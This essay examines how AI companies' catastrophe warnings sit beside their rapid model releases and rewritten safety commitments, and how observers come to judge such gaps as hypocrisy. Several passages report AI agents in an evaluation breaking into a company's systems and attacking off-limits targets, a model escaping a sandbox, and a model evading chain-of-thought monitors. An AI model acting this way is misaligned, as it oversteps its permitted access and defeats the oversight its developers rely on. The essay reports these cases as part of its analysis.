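# How gaps between AI companies' risk warnings and their product releases affect the credibility of their safety claims

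## What AI companies say about danger and what they do

Several of the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell the public that the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they build it quickly and sell it widely. A difference between what a company says and what it does is a *word-deed gap*. The term is neutral, since a gap may have a good or bad explanation. Such gaps matter to outsiders because they depend on these companies for much of what they know about the newest models. The big developers work with a model for weeks before the public sees it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026, so they are often warning about progress that nobody else can observe.

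The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers and remarked that it was unusual for executives to call for tighter rules on a technology that many of them were racing to build.

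The sentence did not require its signers to do anything in particular. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted a text short enough to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. Two months earlier, another nonprofit had circulated a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies.

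On the day the extinction statement appeared, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why anyone would release, and keep improving, a technology that causes such fear. Goudarzi added that people can stop making AI, whereas they can't stop a tsunami. The companies kept building and releasing it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed within three months, and its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. By then the public was still asking much the same question, which Axios worded as "Then why are you racing to build it?"

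### Warnings, assurances and commitments

AI companies make three kinds of *safety claim*, and a new product affects the credibility of each differently. A *warning* is a statement that AI could cause serious harm. An *assurance* is a statement that a given model or practice is safe enough. A *commitment* is a promise to do or not do something. OpenAI made one of each when it announced Astra.

On 1 September, two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in the company's own policy and one that none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In one test against a hardened web browser, it broke out of the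 browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It published some of the evidence for this judgment. On a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from an incident earlier in 2026, when AI agents working through one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after off-limits targets in 56% of the trials, while Astra did so in none.

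OpenAI committed to opening its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first and widening access later. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

Then OpenAI released the model. The release didn't affect whether the warning was true, because Astra would have been just as good at breaking into computers if OpenAI had locked it away. But a release can change whether people think the company believes its own warning, since people don't usually sell what frightens them. Doubts about the company's sincerity matter less for a warning based on tests, which outside experts could in principle repeat, than for a forecast of extinction, where the public has little to go on except the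 speaker's judgment and sincerity.

An assurance of safety is easier to disprove than a warning. If attackers use Astra to do severe harm, OpenAI will have been publicly proven wrong. A few months without such harm would be only weak evidence that it was right, because these disasters are expected to be rare. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial interest in concluding that the model was ready, but it did publish unfavorable results. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors inspect, and it sometimes succeeded in evading those monitors when testers told it to.

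Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" level, one step below Critical, until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI says it complied. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI also decides what counts as "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The commitment therefore offers little comfort to someone who doubts the company's assurance.

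### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

OpenAI's policy is an example of a *safety framework*, a published policy stating which safeguards a company must have in place when its models reach given levels of capability. Safety frameworks are built from *if-then commitments*. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to get them ready.

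Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can remove the model's refusals. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even store it. Part of the rule's appeal is that people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can agree on it, since it places little burden on developers until a model has the dangerous capability.

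By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they would. Karnofsky found that OpenAI and Anthropic tied specific protections to specific capability levels, while Google DeepMind planned to choose protections case by case. Even a detailed framework can leave out what the company will do when a model reaches a given level. When OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Astra reached the Critical level less than a year and a half later.

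An if-then commitment is a company's promise to build AI only under certain conditions. Companies usually haven't promised to stop building it, but a member of the public who hears a chief executive talk about extinction may reasonably expect them to, and may see each new model as a broken promise.

### Three gaps between word and deed

The most visible gap occurs when a company warns of a danger while building the thing it warns about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. About two months later, Anthropic released two stronger models, which *Claude Fable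 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) advertised as faster and cheaper than the previous versions. The release broke no promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks that autumn, as Amodei explained in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But there was still a gap between the tone of the warning and the pace of the business, which raises doubts mainly about whether the speaker means what he says.

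A different gap appears when a company breaks or rewrites a promise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the April 2025 revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise it has broken because the text still stands, but after a revision the company's conduct matches its current policy, and only people who kept the earlier version can see that anything changed. Some revisions are sensible, since companies wrote these policies before they had much experience with the risks. But each revision gives people a reason to discount the company's next commitment, even if they never doubted its warnings.

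Companies can also support regulation in public while lobbying against it. In May 2023, Altman publicly supported regulation. He told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of advanced AI were serious enough to warrant government intervention, and Roose reported that he favored making developers of the largest models register for a government license. There would be a gap if his company's lobbyists were meanwhile asking legislators to weaken or drop such rules. This kind of gap is harder to establish than the others, because lobbying takes place in private meetings and in comments on draft laws. A company that opposes a bill may also want regulation but think that particular bill is badly written, so an observer needs to know what the lobbyists asked for and whether the company ever backed a binding rule that would have put it at a disadvantage.

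### Believing the warning and trusting the company

*Credibility* here means how far listeners believe a particular claim, and *trust* means their willingness to rely on a company to handle a risk. Listeners often have one without the other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied to Amodei's essay within days and agreed with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. Karpf was also willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf advised taking Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

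Some politicians reacted in a similar way that month, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Murphy accepted the warning as true and used it to criticize the companies. A persuasive warning can lower trust because the worse the danger sounds, the less comfortable people may feel leaving it to a business with competitors to beat.

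A bank may also dismiss all of an AI company's talk of extinction and still rely on that company to keep its data safe. So a poll showing that people distrust AI companies does not show that they disbelieve the warnings. People who think the danger is invented have little reason to want new laws against it, but those who believe in the danger and distrust the companies have a strong reason to want inspectors.

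### Three readings of the gap

Axios wrote that when an AI company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Critics who see hypocrisy think the company takes moral credit for worrying about the danger but doesn't let that worry guide what it does.

On the marketing reading, warnings help sell AI because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, noted that talk of danger also suggests that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with fundraising even if it alarms consumers. On the day of the 2023 statement, the linguist Emily Bender wrote a post, quoted by Goudarzi, that described the talk of monsters as a distraction from things the companies were already doing, such as data theft and heavy energy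 use.

The third reading is that the fear is sincere, and that the company builds anyway because it believes others would do so with less care. This is Amodei's own account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. He argues that a careful company can move the rest of the industry toward better practices, and that it has more influence when it is ahead. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

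## How far companies have kept their safety promises

Which of these readings fits a company depends partly on how it treats its promises, many of which are written down. A company can keep a promise, break it, or rewrite it before the situation it covers arises. Sometimes the company only stated an intention, and listeners mistook it for a promise. Ignoring a rule when it applies is worse than dropping a hope once mentioned in a blog post, though critics tend to call anything short of a kept promise a broken one.

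### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws (*red-teaming*), protecting their model weights, and helping people recognize AI-generated audio and images. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

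*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

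The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 items), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, had the six highest scores.

Companies scored much higher on some commitments than on others. They averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated content, but half of them had nothing to label because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do averaged 84%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and even the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) documented only two of the three items. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for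 sharing information with the government.

Eleven companies scored zero on securing their model weights, but they may still have guarded them, because a zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that describes its defenses in detail may help thieves. The method can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments were so loosely worded. For instance, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which is hard to violate and hard to prove they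 have done.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the first safety framework from any AI company, and Anthropic has kept its old versions online, so anyone can compare them. The policy originally defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

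In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward disaster. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

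The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), released in October 2024, still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave the reason that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. These terms were in a footnote, while in the body of the document Anthropic still wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security.

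The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections it already has, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and these now include security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet show that the risk is contained, or if its competitors have all shown that they can contain the risk and Anthropic has fallen short of their standard.

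Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, arguing in the policy that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and according to the research organization RAND, the highest security standard was "currently not possible" for any company to meet. Anthropic could have defined the upper levels to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

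The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications, and the dates suggest that the incentive was real. On 10 February 2026, according to its version history, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that this was getting hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when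 it launched the previous model.

So the pause commitment is one of the promises that a company rewrote before they applied. None of these documents records a case in which the old rule required a pause and Anthropic carried on. Anthropic had already changed a smaller promise before it applied. In 2023 it said it would write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. When it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy offered only a plan to describe the ASL-4 standard in a future update. By then Anthropic had replaced the 2023 promise with one to define each set of safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them.

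There were also some outright breaches, all small. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. After missing the deadline, it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

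Anthropic kept its promise to build the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It has also met some of the public goals it now sets itself in place of firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this goal.

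The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the rewritten policy, argues that readers should judge each change on its merits and not presume that change is bad. Its author worries that people who fear being attacked for every revision will write timid policies from the start. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more favorable one. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't follow. But they also saw a loss, because a pause would have been a more credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously than a release that follows a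 published report conceding the risk is too high.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit after the rewrite. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### OpenAI's framework and its missing computers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has changed in a similar way. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models on four levels of risk. It said it would release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards were in place, and would stop developing any model that remained at Critical. The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and, as the release of Astra showed, lets OpenAI release even a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough. This is a smaller retreat than it sounds, because good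 safeguards could also lower a dangerous model's rating under the old rules.

Other changes in 2025 were more substantial. OpenAI moved several dangers, including models copying themselves and deliberately underperforming on tests, into "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track as established risks. The first framework had also required OpenAI to look for dangers that nobody had identified yet. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework only once such dangers become known.

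In the 2025 version, OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It closely resembles a footnote that Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, though OpenAI's clause is more prominent. Both make a company's safety promise depend on the conduct of its least careful competitor, and both let the company itself decide whether the conditions for relaxing the promise have been met.

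By August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early tests of Astra, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. That month it announced stronger monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Accepting this overhead suggests that OpenAI was not only looking for a way around its rules. But the *Financial Times* also reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

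OpenAI made its most specific promise in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to 20% and the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

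This is the clearest broken promise among the large developers, though OpenAI has some grounds to dispute that. It gave no schedule, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so in principle it could still spend the promised amount on alignment research elsewhere in the company. But researchers had joined the team expecting to have those computers, and the people who were supposed to use them say they never got them.

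### The Seoul summit and missing safety reports

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies worldwide with such frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen were a year late.

The signers had also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 RSP that the policy helped satisfy its Seoul commitments, but the 2026 version contains no such unconditional promise. Anthropic could change its own policy through a procedure it had announced in advance, but doing so doesn't obviously cancel a promise it made alongside governments and other companies.

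Promises to publish safety reports are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a model was released with one. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety document, explaining that it considered the release experimental, and published one some weeks later. In July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month.

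OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The next day, in its revised framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The GPT-4.1 release did not break the promise as worded, but readers would probably not guess that the promise could exclude a major new model, or that OpenAI would decide which models it covered.

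Independent scorecards roughly compare the companies. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asks a panel of experts to grade them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and no other company did better than a D. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so its standards are demanding. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers run, the average developer's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions. On both scorecards, as in the White House study, the leading companies disclose more than the rest but still leave a lot out.

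### Lobbying against the public position

The best-documented case of a company lobbying for weaker regulation than it seemed to want in public concerns OpenAI and the European Union's AI Act. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for AI regulation in the US Senate and on a world tour. That June, *Time* magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that the law should not automatically treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way.

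OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views, that it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft at the time, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It wrote the paper two months before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate, so the company may have changed its mind in between. A firm can also call for licensing of more powerful future models while arguing that GPT-3 isn't dangerous, without contradicting itself.

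In a later case, from August 2024, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. It argued that the federal government should make such rules. That position is coherent, but Congress showed little sign of passing any, so a company that supports only federal rules will look much like one that supports none. OpenAI didn't break a promise in either case, because Altman had never promised to support any particular bill.

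### How an intention comes to sound like a vow

One of the longest disputes over an AI company's promises is about whether Anthropic ever promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. In a 2023 blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised test scores that beat its rivals' best models. Many people who worked on AI safety were shocked, because they had understood that Anthropic would stay near the frontier to study advanced models but would never push it forward.

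Anthropic's defenders pointed out that this was a single line in a long post, and that it expressed a wish. They argued that a person can wish not to do something and still do it for good reasons. They thought worried people had badly wanted one company to behave responsibly and had read hints as a promise.

The critics replied that the blog post was only the easiest evidence to quote, and that people had formed the same impression over several years of conversations with Anthropic's staff, including Amodei. Two very different outsiders, the investor Dustin Moskovitz and the essayist Gwern, reportedly got that impression from talking to Amodei. If all these people had misunderstood, the critics argued, the misunderstanding suited Anthropic, which was raising money and hiring from a community that feared an AI race. They also complained that the company did not publicly explain what it had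 meant when the misunderstanding came to light.

People can feel that a company has broken a promise even when nobody lied. An employee sincerely describes the current plan, perhaps saying it will "probably" happen. The listener, who may be deciding whether to take a job or invest, remembers the plan but forgets the "probably". The company has no strong reason to correct an impression that makes it look good, and in many cases it may not know about it. By the time the plan changes, some people have made serious decisions because of it, and they feel betrayed regardless of the original wording.

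Much the same thing happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), even though it was a formal document. Under most safety frameworks, a company promises to follow its policy until it changes it, and to announce the change. In 2023 Anthropic promised that its board would approve any revision and that it would publish revisions before acting on them. It also warned that one central part of the policy "can and likely will be amended over time". Those terms entitled Anthropic to rewrite the policy in 2026, but it had also written that it expected most updates to be incremental, and it had presented the pause as a firm commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that many people took the pause for a binding promise and that Anthropic failed to correct them. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about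 revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones.

AI companies still publish statements that are easy to mistake for promises. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a certain kind of advanced training run. It described fully rigorous documentation, of the sort the aviation and nuclear industries use, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI did not say who should require the documents, or that it would halt its own training without them.

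## How observers decide that an inconsistency is hypocrisy

Two people can learn of the same broken promise or product release and disagree about whether the company is a hypocrite. Psychologists have studied such disagreements mostly by asking volunteers to judge characters in short stories who break rules they had urged on others. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) combines this research into a two-step model. Observers notice a gap between words and deeds, then look for an explanation. They condemn the person if they decide that the gap exists because the person claimed an undeserved moral benefit.

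A moral benefit is a reward people have to earn by being good, such as a virtuous reputation, other people's trust, or the right to tell others how to behave. The paper's main example is Ron Shaich, a former chief executive of the restaurant chain Panera Bread, who spoke up for workers' rights but in 2015 replaced many of his cashiers with machines. A customer who thinks Shaich wanted praise for supporting workers without having to pay them will call him a hypocrite. Another customer may see the same inconsistency but have little reason to condemn him, because they think he could only pay decent wages by employing fewer people.

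*Perceived hypocrisy* is the judgment that a gap between a company's words and actions comes from the company claiming moral credit it has not earned. This judgment depends on the observer as well as the company.

### Noticing the gap

Many gaps between words and conduct are open to dispute. William Bennett, a former US education secretary, edited *The Book of Virtues* and then gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics said he had preached virtue while practicing vice, and his defenders replied that he had never spoken against gambling. Effron and colleagues suggest that both sides described the same facts at different levels of abstraction, and that the more abstractly people describe what someone preached, the more kinds of conduct can contradict it.

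How inconsistent an AI company seems can depend on how concretely its actions are described. "Anthropic says AI is dangerous and sells it anyway" sounds like a flat contradiction. A more concrete description is that Amodei called for slower progress, not a halt, and his company kept releasing models. Some readers will see a much smaller gap in that version, or none.

Observers also differ in how closely they watch for inconsistency. In a survey of 1,944 employees at 107 hotels, Black employees rated the same managers as less true to their word than White employees did. The researchers favored the explanation that experience of prejudice had taught Black employees to watch powerful people for broken promises. Effron and colleagues suggest that a bad experience with one manager could make people quicker to notice when the next one breaks a promise. If so, people who felt misled by one AI company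 would examine its rivals' promises more closely.

Observers pay closer attention to whether people live up to caring claims than to selfish ones. In another study, graduate students imagined a thesis adviser who either claimed to have her students' interests at heart or said that she put her own first. The students rated the caring adviser as much less consistent when she failed to help, but whether the selfish adviser helped made little difference to her rating. A company that says it exists to benefit humanity may therefore face a stricter test than one that says it exists to make money.

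Observers' motives also affect when they allege hypocrisy. People are quicker to accuse enemies than friends, according to London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024). *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out an inconsistency when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them.

Speakers tend to underestimate how bad their inconsistencies look to others. Effron and colleagues describe preliminary results from an experiment in which people recorded a video preaching either environmentalism or good time management, then wrote about a time they had failed to live up to one of those values. They underestimated how much a mismatch between the video and the essay would lower a stranger's opinion of them. Executives who know the reasons for each of their decisions could easily make the same mistake.

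### What observers object to

Some scholars instead equate hypocrisy with inconsistency, so that anyone who fails to practice what they preach is a hypocrite. Others define it as judging other people more harshly than oneself (a double standard) or as professing better values than one holds (insincerity).

Effron and colleagues think each definition fits some cases but misses what ordinary people mean by hypocrisy. A smoker who warns others off tobacco but is too addicted to quit is inconsistent, yet many people would put that down to weakness. When researchers asked volunteers for everyday examples of hypocrisy, some involved no double standard. People can also see hypocrisy without insincerity. In one study, 75% of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed mother to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo, though few people would doubt that the mother meant it. On this view, she is hypocritical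 because she lacks the right to forbid it.

The tattooed mother's case is relevant to the defense that AI companies give most often, which is that their fear is sincere. A chief executive accused of faking his fear can try to show that he is really afraid, but that doesn't answer some critics, who accept that he is afraid and still object that a company racing to build AI has no right to ask for the public's trust.

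People can also seem hypocritical without contradicting anything they said themselves. In four experiments reported in *Hypocrisy by association*, by Effron, Lucas and O'Connor, participants judged an employee's misdeed more harshly when it went against values their employer promoted. In related work, participants read about a chief executive who asked the government for debt relief in 2008. They thought him more hypocritical if a predecessor had campaigned against debt relief for other organizations in 1965. An AI company that breaks an old promise might therefore seem hypocritical even if its leaders have changed since it made the promise.

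Research on companies gives some support to the simpler view that inconsistency is enough. In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs (2020) argue that people can come to see a firm as hypocritical because of either deceptive practices or merely inconsistent behavior. If so, a company that often changes its policies could get a reputation for hypocrisy even if nobody thinks it was seeking moral credit. But three studies in Demasi and Voegtlin's *When the Private and the Public Self Don't Align* (2022) found that people who care more about displaying their morality than about living by it reacted less negatively when a company's conduct contradicted its public commitments.

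### False signals and open admissions

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, propose that a misdeed seems worse in someone who has condemned it because the condemnation was a false signal. Listeners infer that someone who condemns cheating doesn't cheat. If the speaker does cheat, they resent having given the speaker credit for not cheating.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies that tested this. In Study 1, 619 people read about characters who discussed someone else's wrongdoing, such as a runner who took banned drugs or a student who cheated on a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only if they had no information about that character's own behavior. In Study 2, condemning bad conduct improved a character's reputation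 more than saying outright "I don't do that".

Study 3 compared hypocrites with liars. Participants read, for example, about Becky, who downloads music illegally. In one version she had just said that illegal downloading was wrong (the hypocrite), in another she had said that she didn't do it (the liar), and in a third she had said nothing (the silent wrongdoer). The 451 participants rated silent wrongdoers at about 45 points on average, liars at 36 and hypocrites at 32. So misleading people lowered the ratings a lot, but the difference between hypocrites and liars was small. In a later replication, 338 participants again rated liars and hypocrites well below silent wrongdoers. Liars averaged 36 and hypocrites 35, which was not a reliable difference, but the replication had too few participants to detect a difference as small as the original one.

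In Study 4, some characters condemned a misdeed but admitted that they sometimes committed it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never condemned anyone. Their words and deeds conflicted just as much as an ordinary hypocrite's, so inconsistency alone can't explain why people judge hypocrites more harshly. In Study 5, participants did not forgive a character who condemned one misdeed, committed it, and admitted to a different but equally serious one. Confessing to just any misdeed therefore doesn't win sympathy, and an admission helps only if it corrects the false impression that the speaker's words created.

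By this logic, an AI company that admits to one shortcoming should not expect leniency about another. Anthropic warned in 2023 that part of its scaling policy would probably change, but this did not correct the impression that the pause was permanent.

More recent studies confirm this penalty but show that it varies. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two preregistered experiments with 962 people. Participants blamed a person more for the same environmentally damaging act if that person had spoken out for climate protection than if they had kept quiet. Strong supporters of climate policy imposed a smaller penalty. The climate example is closer to the AI case than illegal downloads are, because the speaker warns of a danger and adds to it. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*,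 likewise conclude from a review of the research that hypocrites "can—but do not always" fare worse than ordinary wrongdoers.

Being honest about one's own standards can also hurt a person's social standing, though. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. People who said that it is sometimes okay to lie, and behaved accordingly, faced harsher social penalties than people who said that lying is always wrong and then lied. This is compatible with Jordan's result, despite the apparent conflict, because the speakers were doing different things. An honest hypocrite upholds the rule and admits to breaking it, while a speaker who says that lying is sometimes fine weakens the rule.

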